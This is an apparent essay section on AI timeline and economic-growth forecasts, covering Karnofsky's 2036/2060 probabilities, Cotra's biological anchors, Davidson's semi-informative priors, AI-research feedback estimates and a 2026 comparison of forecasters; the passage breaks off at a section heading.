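The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, argues that the underlying trends point to slower growth. Scientific progress is slowing, he says, and the decades-long shrinking of transistors on computer chips is coming to an end. Like Murphy, he thinks many machines are already close to their maximum efficiency.

In a companion essay last updated in 2022, Vinding suggests that economic growth may have peaked between 1960 and 1980, because it has slowed while the economy kept doubling. He argues that the chance that the peak has passed is too large to ignore, but doesn't claim that it probably has.

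Slower population growth accounts for about one percentage point of that slowdown. AI workers could in principle make up for it, so the slowdown is better evidence about an economy without advanced AI than about one with it. Some of Vinding's evidence on computing is also out of date. He thought the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had stopped growing after 2018, but it has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to research cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Much of that growth came from higher spending, so his point about the limits of chips may still be right.

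In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Nobel prize-winning economist William Nordhaus looked for signs in the data that a growth explosion was approaching. He reasoned that if computing could easily replace other inputs, capital's share of income should be rising and productivity growth should be speeding up. Most of his tests were negative. A few trends pointed towards an explosion, but at their recent pace they would take about a century to produce one.

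More recent figures lead to a similar result. Jones and Tonetti estimate that capital's share of income in American private business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. If it kept rising in a straight line, it would reach Davidson's 75% threshold around 2107. This kind of test can only extend existing trends, so it would miss a sudden change in what AI can do.

### What the economic data show

Growth in total output has not visibly accelerated yet. In 2025 the world economy and the advanced economies grew at close to their usual rates.

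Faster growth wouldn't necessarily mean that AI was making people more productive. GDP includes investment in data centres whether or not anyone benefits from using them. If a country raises its spending on data centres from 1% to 2% of GDP in one year and imports half of the equipment, this adds about half a percentage point to growth that year. If spending then stays at 2% of GDP, the boost to growth disappears. But AI that helps people produce more can keep adding to growth as long as it keeps improving and spreading.

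Most companies have yet to notice such gains. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine out of ten reported no effect from AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three. Because output would rise less than productivity, they seem to be planning to use slightly less labour.

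Economists' estimates of the effect over a decade also vary. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and Aghion and Simon Bunel, who expect it to add 0.7. Acemoglu's effect would be nearly impossible to detect in the statistics. Aghion and Bunel's would raise American productivity growth by more than half, but that would still be far from explosive growth.

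Software is a good place to look for weak links, because AI has changed programming more than most jobs. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. If coding were about 36% of the cost of a release and the elasticity were one half, a 180% increase in coding would raise releases by 30%. Testing, design and deciding what to build would be the weak links. But programmers may also be writing more code than they need, in which case coding activity exaggerates what AI has achieved.

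### Feedback in AI research

AI could improve much faster if it became good enough at AI research, even while the rest of the economy changed little. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, ask whether this feedback is strong enough to keep progress accelerating with the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power fixed.

Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. In their model, the process sustains itself if

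return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of algorithms on AI > 1

They estimate the first term by comparing two growth rates. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, so training a model to a given level of capability takes a third as much computing power as it did a year earlier. Research inputs have also roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is about 1. For the third term, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by *e* (about 2.7) raises the score by about 6.5 points. The condition therefore holds if each additional point makes AI research at least 15% more productive (1/6.5).

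The second term is the hardest to measure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff said in a survey that using Claude made them about four times as productive. If all of that gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%, which is below the threshold. Meeting the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain.

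The group thinks the fourfold figure is probably too high. Technical workers in a separate survey by the research organisation METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A doubling over 16 points would be only about 4% a point. Programming is also just one part of AI research, so research output rises by less than programmers' speed does.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate in which algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. If research inputs still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, so the 9% estimate would be enough for self-sustaining feedback. But research inputs may also have grown faster recently, which would raise the threshold. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. It is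 a reasonable best guess that feedback isn't yet self-sustaining, but the error in these numbers is larger than the gap between 9% and 15%.

#### Weak links inside AI research

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and more ideas may be of little use without more tests. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and the rest for the final training of its models.

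AI may also improve some algorithms much more than others. If training requires two processes, eliminating the computation for one still leaves all the computation for the other. Progress would then come in a spurt, then stall until AI could improve the second process too. Some algorithms are also close to their limits. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast.

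Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely to begin with narrow skills, such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can quickly check the answer. AI might then get better at designing AI without becoming equally good at nursing, construction or management. But higher revenue could pay for more computing power and data, which would add a second source of feedback.

### What the early years would look like

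Slow growth now doesn't rule out an explosion later, because weak links delay most of the growth until nearly all tasks are automated. Suppose AI takes over 1% of the economy's original tasks each year and does them almost for free, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, and workers can move freely to the remaining tasks. Output grows by 2% in the first year, by 4% a year once half the tasks are automated, and by 11% a year after 80% are. Growth passes 30% a year only after 92% of the tasks are automated.

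For most of this period, an economist looking only at GDP could easily conclude that AI wasn't changing the growth rate much. The path to stagnation could look similar at first, because AI might keep improving and make some goods very cheap while a fixed set of human tasks took a growing share of spending.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, capital's share of income rises towards 100% if machines take over every task and falls towards zero if some tasks always need people, so the share would eventually distinguish the two cases. It can be misleading in the short run because automation raises it while better machines lower it. A more direct sign of acceleration would be final output rising as AI takes over the tasks that now limit it, such as choosing research questions or doing skilled manual work.

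Feedback in AI research could be equally hard to recognise. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the process and finds that AI development can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and that rapid progress can also occur without self-amplification. Improvements shared between companies can make the industry as a whole self-amplifying when no single company is. The speed of progress is therefore a poor test of self-amplification. A better test would measure how much each new model raises research productivity, and whether that gain is growing faster than research is getting harder.

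A collapse might come without any warning in economic data, because output could grow normally, or faster than usual, until it happened. Jones points out that weak links could make AI more dangerous even while they delay its benefits, because an attacker needs to break only one of them. An AI with superhuman hacking skills could do great damage to the financial system long before AI could run the rest of the economy.

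## How Karnofsky reached his probabilities for 2036 and 2060

In 2021 Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He used his own judgment to reach these figures after comparing a survey of AI researchers with two forecasts by colleagues at Open Philanthropy, Cotra's "biological anchors" and Davidson's "semi-informative priors".

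| Source | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Biological anchors | More than 10% | 50% (by 2055) | 80% |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's own estimate | More than 10% | 50% | Two-thirds |

The three sources define the AI they forecast differently. Karnofsky thinks this matters little, because each definition describes AI at least as capable as the kind he has in mind. If anything, their probabilities should be slightly too low for his purpose.

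### AI that automates research

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky uses the name PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", for AI that would do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA could be one system or many, with some writing papers, others checking them for errors and others assigning the work. It wouldn't have to do everything a person can, so he prefers the idea to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI).

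To show how training might work, Karnofsky imagines an AI playing a game called "Cause scientific and technological advancement". Its moves include downloading papers and designing experiments, and human judges score how much each move helps. He considers this wildly impractical and instead expects companies to develop many separate systems for different jobs, using data from people who already do those jobs, until together they cover everything.

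PASTA would end the shortage of researchers. The systems could copy themselves, and more copies would produce more ideas, including ideas for making further copies more cheaply. But in Erdil and Besiroglu's model of growth, automating research alone isn't enough to keep growth accelerating. PASTA might therefore arrive without explosive growth, unless its inventions soon automated production as well. The definition also doesn't specify how much faster research would have to become, so a doubling and a thousandfold increase would both count, despite their very different effects on the economy.

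### What AI researchers expected

In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky explains why he distrusts forecasts based on how impressive AI systems are becoming. Computers beat the best human chess players long before they could reliably tell a dog from a cat, so AI doesn't progress in the order in which people learn. He has also often seen one researcher call a new result huge while another called it minor.

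Karnofsky used a survey, which at least averages such impressions. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. The 352 who replied (21%) estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Their combined answers gave the 20%, 50% and 70% in the table.

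The survey asked some of the researchers instead when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The date with a 50% chance was 2138 for every occupation and 2061 for every task, although the answers should have been almost the same because occupations consist of tasks. Other respondents estimated when machines would be able to do AI research. Their median answer was 2104, which is 43 years after the date for every task, even though AI research is one of those tasks.

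Karnofsky infers that the researchers weren't thinking very hard about the questions. He still used the earlier dates, which came from the larger group, but nothing in the survey shows they are the better forecast. When asked about occupations, the researchers gave a 10% chance by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2138. A straight line between those points gives about 19% by 2060 and 35% by 2100. So the survey supports his estimate for 2036 with either wording, but his estimates for 2060 and 2100 only with the wording he chose.

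Later surveys haven't removed the problem. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which researchers again put the 50% date for human-level AI at 2060. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) compares both wordings with far more respondents. In its 2023 survey, the 50% dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

### Biological anchors

Karnofsky wanted to extrapolate something more measurable than opinion. Someone who watches the temperature of water rise from 21 to 66 degrees can predict when it will boil, even though no bubbles have appeared. Cotra's 2020 report uses computing power as the equivalent of temperature. Karnofsky found hers the most informative forecast and summarised it on Cold Takes.

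Cotra estimates what it would cost to train an AI model the size of a human brain to do the hardest things people do, and when someone could afford it. Training means letting a model try a task over and over while a program adjusts the model's internal settings, called parameters. The estimate has four steps:

1. Set the size of the model. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, and Cotra counts each as one parameter. She then multiplies by ten in case AI is less efficient than the brain, which gives 10^15 parameters. GPT-3, the largest known language model when Karnofsky wrote, had 175 billion, or about 1/5,700 as many.

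2. Set the length of the task. Recognising a cat takes a person about a second, but a scientific project can take months, and training costs more when each attempt takes longer. Some long tasks may break down into short ones. An AI that can read half an essay and write a good next sentence might finish the essay by doing this repeatedly.

3. Work out the cost. If each attempt took days, weeks or months of intensive thinking, training the model in 2021 would have cost roughly $10^18, far more than all the wealth in the world.

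4. Project costs and budgets. Better chips and algorithms make training cheaper, while a growing AI industry can spend more on it, eventually $1 trillion or beyond. The forecast date is when the budget covers the cost.

Suppose the cost halves every two years, an invented rate, and that somebody will eventually pay $1 trillion. The cost has to fall by a factor of a million, which takes 20 halvings, or 40 years, so training becomes affordable in about 2061. If the attempts could be a thousand times shorter, it would take only ten halvings and the date would be 2041. If the cost halved every three years, the 2061 date would move to 2081. As with the number of atoms in the galaxy, even a huge error in the starting figure has a limited effect, and the rate of change matters more.

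Cotra spreads her probability over several hypotheses about how much computing power transformative AI would require, and reserves 10% for the possibility that they are all too low. The most demanding hypothesis is that developers would have to repeat evolution, performing as many computations as the brains of all the animals that have ever lived. Even on that assumption, there is about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100.

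Cotra's best guess was an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036, but she thought anything from about 2% to 45% might be defensible. Her plausible dates for a 50% chance ranged from about 2040 at the most aggressive to about 2090 at the most cautious. Karnofsky's estimate of 50% by 2060 doesn't show most of this uncertainty.

#### Is computing power the real obstacle?

The method treats computing power as "a key bottleneck to AI progress", in the words of Epoch AI's explainer. But developers also need data, skilled researchers, and a way to let an AI practise a task millions of times and score each attempt. Practice and scoring on that scale are hard to arrange for a task like running a laboratory. Some tasks may be impossible to learn by trial and error, however much computing power is available.

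Cotra's dates may also be too late. Better algorithms might need far less training, and several specialised systems might together do what her method assigns to one enormous model. Her reviewers argued most about the length of tasks, and some thought the important ones would take much less computation to learn than she assumed.

Other critics think the human brain reasons in a way that no amount of training can reproduce. Karnofsky replies that people who say this have a poor record of predicting which tasks AI would fail at. Even if AI needs a fundamental breakthrough, researchers have decades to find it.

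Karnofsky concedes most of the weaknesses in his follow-up, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He is almost certain that nobody will build transformative AI the way Cotra's calculation assumes. He uses her work to judge when it would become surprising for such AI not to exist. By 2060, according to her projections, developers could afford the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing, and would have had 40 years to deal with other obstacles.

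This is a good answer to the complaint that the method is unrealistic. But the date then depends on whether money and time will overcome those other obstacles, which Cotra didn't measure. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) credits her with predicting the AI boom and recognizing that AI would keep improving as developers used more computing power. That supports her choice to track computing power, but not any particular date.

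### Semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, deliberately ignores how AI works. He imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956, when AI research began. Once a year, this person hears how much effort researchers have put in and that they haven't yet built AGI. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, for no more money, and asks how probable this person should think it is that AGI will be built by 2036.

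He starts with the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for events whose probability nobody knows. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2). An inventor who has failed for four years therefore has a 1 in 6 chance next year. If that year fails too, the chance drops to 1 in 7, and so on. The chance of five more failures is

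5/6 × 6/7 × 7/8 × 8/9 × 9/10 = 5/10

so the inventor has an even chance of succeeding within five years.

AI researchers had failed for 64 years by the end of 2020, which gave them a 1 in 66 chance of succeeding in 2021. The chance of failing every year from 2021 through 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, or 65/81. That leaves about a 20% chance of success by the end of 2036.

Davidson thinks this is much too high. Before any failures, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years, but ambitious research projects rarely succeed so fast. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long an attempt lasts. If each attempt lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of success within ten years rises to 99%.

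He therefore replaces the initial 1/2 with a smaller chance, 1/*N*. In the version he prefers, the chance of success within the next *m* years, after *n* years of failure, is

*m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

With *n* at 64, this gives:

| Chance of success in the first year | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 20% | 38% | 55% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 20% | 33% |
| 1/300 | 4% | 10% | 18% |
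| 1/1,000 | 1% | 4% | 7% |

Davidson favours the range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure. He chose it by comparing AGI with other achievements. For example, the 11 major scientific and technological efforts he lists took a median of 75 years. Inventions that change work as much as AGI would appear less than once a century. He calls all these comparisons fairly weak.

Decades of failure lower the estimated chance of AGI only a little. Someone in 1956 who gave AGI a 1/300 chance of arriving in the first year would have given it a 5.1% chance of arriving within 16 years. After 64 years of failure, the chance for the next 16 years is still 4.2%. Anyone who now puts that chance much lower must have thought from the start that AGI would probably take many centuries.

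Counting years also treats 1960 and 2030 alike, although far more people will be working on AI in 2030. Davidson's central estimate for 2036 rises from 4% to 8% if he measures effort by the amount of research done, and to 15% if he measures it by the computing power used to develop the largest AI systems. He gives each of the three measures a weight of 30% and leaves 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. This produces the 8% in Karnofsky's table, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

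The method assumes that every attempt has the same unknown chance of success, as if AGI could come from one lucky experiment. Davidson also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances for the first years, but after a few decades their results were within a factor of two of his simpler model's. A more serious problem is the lack of good data for choosing the first-year chance, which largely determines the answer.

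Cold Takes presents Davidson's figures as a starting point to which people should add what they know about AI. By our calculation, going from Davidson's 8% to Karnofsky's 10% for 2036 takes almost no added evidence. Going from 13% to 50% for 2060 takes evidence about seven times as likely to appear if transformative AI arrives by then as if it doesn't, and going from 20% to two-thirds for 2100 takes a factor of eight. These factors are far smaller than the one of about 175 that Karnofsky needs for his claim about the most important century.

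### What the growth evidence contributes

Karnofsky uses the long record of economic growth to answer people who find the idea too wild, not to set any of his dates. They could object that the economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, while PASTA might make it grow by 100% a year or more, and that the world doesn't change that fast.

Karnofsky replies that it has changed that much before, if we look back thousands of years instead of two hundred. Roodman's curve, extended forward, reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Davidson's growth report found no good economic reason to dismiss transformative AI this century. If so, a forecast of radical change needs less evidence than it would if growth had always been steady. But Karnofsky accepts that the lack of any acceleration today is a reason to be sceptical of transformative AI by 2036.

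In Davidson's view, the curve reaching 30% growth in 2043 does not show that AI must arrive by then, even if only AI could cause such growth. The inference is circular, because the curve assumes the feedback between output and population that AI would first have to restore. Even after AI restored it, the curve would be a poor guide, because growth would depend on how cheaply people could make and run AI workers rather than on how fast human populations once grew.

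Karnofsky also considers the complaint that experts have always said human-level AI was close. An Open Philanthropy review of past forecasts found that experts mainly said this from 1956 to about 1973. The excitement of the early 1980s was more about commercial programs for narrow tasks. There have been fewer false alarms than people tend to think, though the first lasted about 17 years and is still a reason for caution.

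### From surprise to a probability

To turn all this into numbers, Karnofsky asked how surprised he would be if nobody had developed transformative AI by 2060. His answer was "at least mildly surprised", which on most subjects he would translate into a 60–65% probability that it will be developed by then. He lowered this to 50% because he thinks a claim this unusual carries a significant burden of proof. The growth evidence affects the size of this reduction, since he would presumably have lowered the figure further if he had thought that growth was always steady.

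Karnofsky also gives the range of estimates he could sympathise with for each date:

| Date | His estimate | Estimates he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10–50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25–75% |
| 2100 | Two-thirds | 33–90% |

#### The chance in any one year

His estimates imply a different chance of success per year in each period. If the probability is *P*₁ at the start of a period of *m* years and *P*₂ at the end, the average yearly chance *h*, assuming it hasn't happened yet, satisfies

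(1 − *h*)^*m* = (1 − *P*₂) / (1 − *P*₁)

| Period | Karnofsky | Survey of AI researchers | Semi-informative priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2036 | 0.7% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 2036–2060 | 2.4% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 2060–2100 | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.2% |

The 0.7% yearly chance is a minimum, because Karnofsky says "more than" 10%. If he had said 20%, his yearly chances would be 1.5% until 2036 and 1.9% until 2060, the same as the survey's. The chance would still peak between 2036 and 2060. This fits his reliance on Cotra, because computing power becomes plentiful around the middle of the century, and if transformative AI still hasn't arrived by 2060, something else is probably missing. If the chance stayed at 2.4% a year after 2060, the total would reach 81% by 2100, close to Cotra's 80%, so Karnofsky is more cautious than she is about the later decades.

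#### A test of the essay

In 2022 a team of readers red-teamed the essay, making an organised attempt to find its faults. They confirmed that Karnofsky had reported his three numerical sources accurately, and they judged his estimates reasonable. But they wanted him to define transformative AI more precisely and explain how much weight he gave each source. They also warned that forecasts that AI will arrive early could do harm if they led developers to race one another and neglect safety.

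The missing weights matter more than the team's verdict suggests. When the team fitted curves to the three sources and combined them in several ways, they got between 27% and 41% for 2060, which is below 50%. Part of the gap arises because they fitted the curves only to the figures for 2036 and 2100. Their curves for the survey therefore give about 41% in 2060, while the survey itself gives 50%.

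But a plain average of the sources' own figures is also too low. If biological anchors gives about 53% by 2060, the average of 50%, 53% and 13% is 39%. To get to 50%, Karnofsky has to give Davidson's figures almost no weight as a forecast, which is consistent with using them only as a starting point. But that leaves him with two sources for his best-known number, a survey whose answers change by decades with the wording and a report from his own organisation.

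### Acting without expert consensus

Six of the nine documents in Karnofsky's summary came from Open Philanthropy, which he then helped to run. He points this out, and he agrees with critics that the people discussing these questions are too few and too alike. Outside specialists reviewed the reports by Cotra and Davidson, but not Roodman's model or the history of AI forecasts. Some reviewers disagreed strongly with parts of the reports, but Karnofsky says none showed that a report contradicted a clear expert consensus.

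Trammell has explained how a small group can become overconfident even if everyone in it reasons honestly. Suppose an argument has ten steps, and at each step 10% of the people still following it find a flaw and reject it. Only 35% will accept the conclusion. But whichever flaw a sceptic points to, 90% of the people who considered that step will think the sceptic is wrong. The believers will feel that they have answered every objection, although most people who considered the argument rejected it.

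Karnofsky has no field of experts to settle the matter. AI researchers know the technology, but building it is different from forecasting it. He compares relying on them to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. He also isn't sure the work would fit naturally in universities, since it is more like predicting elections than doing political science.

Karnofsky argues that there may not be time to wait until hundreds or thousands of experts have debated these claims and reached agreement. In January 2020 there were few cases of COVID-19, and nothing in daily life suggested a global emergency. But case numbers were growing exponentially, and people who extrapolated them could see the danger coming. If transformative AI is similar, every extra year of preparation is valuable.

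He also thinks that taking the claims seriously is the best way to find out if they are wrong. When he and his colleagues first took their ideas to economists and AI researchers, the ideas were too vague for anyone to refute. They commissioned the technical reports partly to give critics something definite to attack. He became more convinced through this process. But he admits that experts may not bother to answer a claim they think is silly. The lack of a devastating reply is therefore only modest evidence for the claims.

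Karnofsky relied on that lack of replies in an email to the economist Tyler Cowen, published on Marginal Revolution as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022). He wrote that specific arguments for a date after 2100 seem "reasonably close to nonexistent", so he didn't see how anyone could put the chance of transformative AI this century much below one in three.

Davidson's priors give a 20% probability by 2100 without any specific argument for a late date, and someone who found the survey and biological anchors unconvincing would have little reason to move far from that figure. But they might still agree with Karnofsky about what to do, because a one in five chance of something as important as the Industrial Revolution would also justify preparing for it.

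## Forecasts since 2021 and where the probabilities stand now

Cotra, whose report did most to support Karnofsky's dates, soon moved her own forecast earlier. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) put the chance of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 (up from a best guess of 18% in 2020) and 60% by 2050. Her median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, moved from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*).

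Part of this shift came from Cotra's view that less capable AI would be enough. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, she explained that she defined transformative AI by its effect on growth. She had pictured systems that could do nearly everything a remote worker can do, especially in science. By 2022 she thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers would quickly build the rest. If people needed ten years to develop an AI scientist, and AI helpers made them ten times as fast, they would need only one year. A commenter objected that experiments also need computing power, which more researchers don't supply. If that is right, the gap between automating AI research and 30% growth could be long, and her 2040 date is partly a forecast of the earlier milestone.

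Her figures imply an annual chance of about 4% in the early 2030s, 6% from 2036 to 2040, and 2% in the 2040s. She expected the chance to fall because companies can't keep increasing their spending on AI at the present rate for decades.

Cotra's 2020 model also contained a large error. It assumed that better algorithms would make training 30% more efficient each year, but according to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast the true figure was about 200%. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model. Better algorithms alone would take 53 years to make training a million times more efficient at 30% a year, but only 13 years at 200%.

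Cotra now works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year. Her test was whether the leading company's progress would slow by less than a quarter if it dismissed all its technical staff. She expected nothing too extreme to happen in 2026. In a March post on the same blog, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she still thought 10% was about right, but she could no longer find a reliable trend that ruled out automation soon.

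### Karnofsky's later view

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. In an interview recorded that July, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he saw an even chance that AI would make several years' worth of progress within six to twelve months once it could match human AI researchers.

Karnofsky imagines a company with a few dozen excellent researchers that suddenly hires a million more like them. Some argue that little would change, because the company would have no more chips for experiments. Karnofsky replies that companies pay enormous sums for one more top researcher, so they evidently don't believe that computing power is the only constraint. He adds that a company with plenty of talent and few chips would shift to work that needs less computing. He is confident that progress would speed up, but doubts whether it would do so enough for an explosion.

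This gives a way to update Karnofsky's forecast without a new date from him. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, about double his earlier estimate. Multiplying that by Karnofsky's even odds gives roughly a 15% chance of an explosion in AI capabilities beginning around then. That exceeds Karnofsky's 10% minimum for 2036, and seven years sooner. But weak links in the rest of the economy would still have to be overcome before an explosion in capabilities led to an economic one.

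Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic's success because his wife is its president and a co-founder.

### Longer tasks and automated research

METR's best-known measure is an AI's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the AI completes half the time. Wiblin (2026) says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that this horizon doubled every seven months until the middle of 2024 and every four months after that. In January Cotra expected it to reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. METR's collection includes 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

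Anthropic offers a more direct sign that AI is speeding up research. In June it said that Claude wrote 80% of its code, according to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*. By October it was saying that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks, according to the blogger Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Both figures are the company's own, and neither measures how much AI speeds up research.

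METR addressed that question in a report in early November. According to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast on certain tests as a year earlier. More computing power couldn't explain the difference, which apparently came from AI's help with the research. This is the best evidence so far that the feedback has begun, but it falls short of a sustained doubling of research speed and covers only one company's models on selected tests.

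#### Why the measurements may mislead

METR doesn't have enough hard tasks to tell models apart above the level of Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval for that model's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so a forecaster who extends the trend from the point estimate could be starting more than one doubling too high or about two and a half doublings too low.

Wiblin gives several reasons why even an accurate figure would exaggerate how close AI is to replacing people. The tasks are well-defined programming jobs, which AI companies can train for because a computer can check the answer. METR also compares the AI with people who are new to the code, and someone who worked with the code every day might finish some tasks in a tenth of the time. Trying twice also isn't enough to make up for a 50% success rate, because by METR's rule of thumb, a model always completes about a third of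 the tasks at its time horizon, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest.

AI models do much worse at open-ended work. Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a café in Stockholm, where it hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no way to cook them. After two months, the café's bank balance had dropped from $18,000 to $2,000. On a new test of month-long office projects, the best model got everything right on about 3% of tasks. Wiblin considers it a major open question whether AI is improving faster at this kind of work or at programming, since nobody has a common scale for the two.

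That uncertainty matters for Karnofsky's forecast because PASTA, his name for AI that automates science, would have to choose research questions, run laboratories and recover from its own mistakes. AI's programming ability is good evidence that part of this work will soon be automated, but weaker evidence that the rest will be.

### The forecasts compared

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May. The question set a high bar for AGI, requiring a commercial system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, and to cost no more than five times as much. The panellists forecast when most of the panel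 would agree that such a system exists.

Other forecasters use different definitions. Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, asks when AI will both be powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong and be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, asks when AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge work. The AI Futures Project, whose co-founder Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of a rapid takeoff. Metaculus is a website that combines the public's forecasts.

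| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to happen | Year with even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, survey of AI researchers | September 2026 | Human-level AI | 2042 |
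| Ord | 2026 | AI doubles the rate of technological progress | 2038 |
| Alexander | June 2026 | AI can do 90% of knowledge work | 2034 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | The first general AI system | 2032 |
| Kokotajlo | 2026 | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The panel's 2050 is the median date for AGI only if it arrives before 2100, which the panel's median expert considers 80% likely. Multiplying by that 80% gives an overall chance of about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. This is very close to Karnofsky's 2060, though the two forecasts use different criteria.

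#### How much depends on the definition

The panel also answered a question closer to Karnofsky's original definition of transformative AI, which is AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. It rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Electricity is level 8, agriculture is level 9, and the rise of humans is level 10. On average, the experts gave level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance. The superforecasters gave 23% and 8.5%.

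The experts give a 35% chance that AI will have an impact at least as great as agriculture's by 2040, but only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Some of the gap arises because the first figure is an average, which a few very confident experts can pull up, while the second comes from medians. The rest suggests that many of the experts think AI could transform the world before it meets the strict definition of AGI, so the 2050 date is a poor substitute for a forecast of transformative AI.

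Different definitions don't explain most of the variation in the table, though. If they did, the hardest milestones would have the latest dates. Kokotajlo's milestone is AI that matches top experts at virtually everything, and he expects it in 2030, while Ord sets an arguably lower bar and expects AI to reach it in 2038. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil all forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and their medians were very different because they disagreed about how AI would develop.

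Kokotajlo and Ord have different medians, but their probability ranges overlap. Kokotajlo thinks 2028 is the single most likely year for AI to match top experts, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will do so by then, and a 10% chance that it will take until after 2050. Ord's 80% range is 3 to 100 years. He argues that everyone should have a wide range because informed people disagree so much. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 interview, he adds that AI's attempts to improve itself might not work at all.

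#### Which way the forecasts have moved

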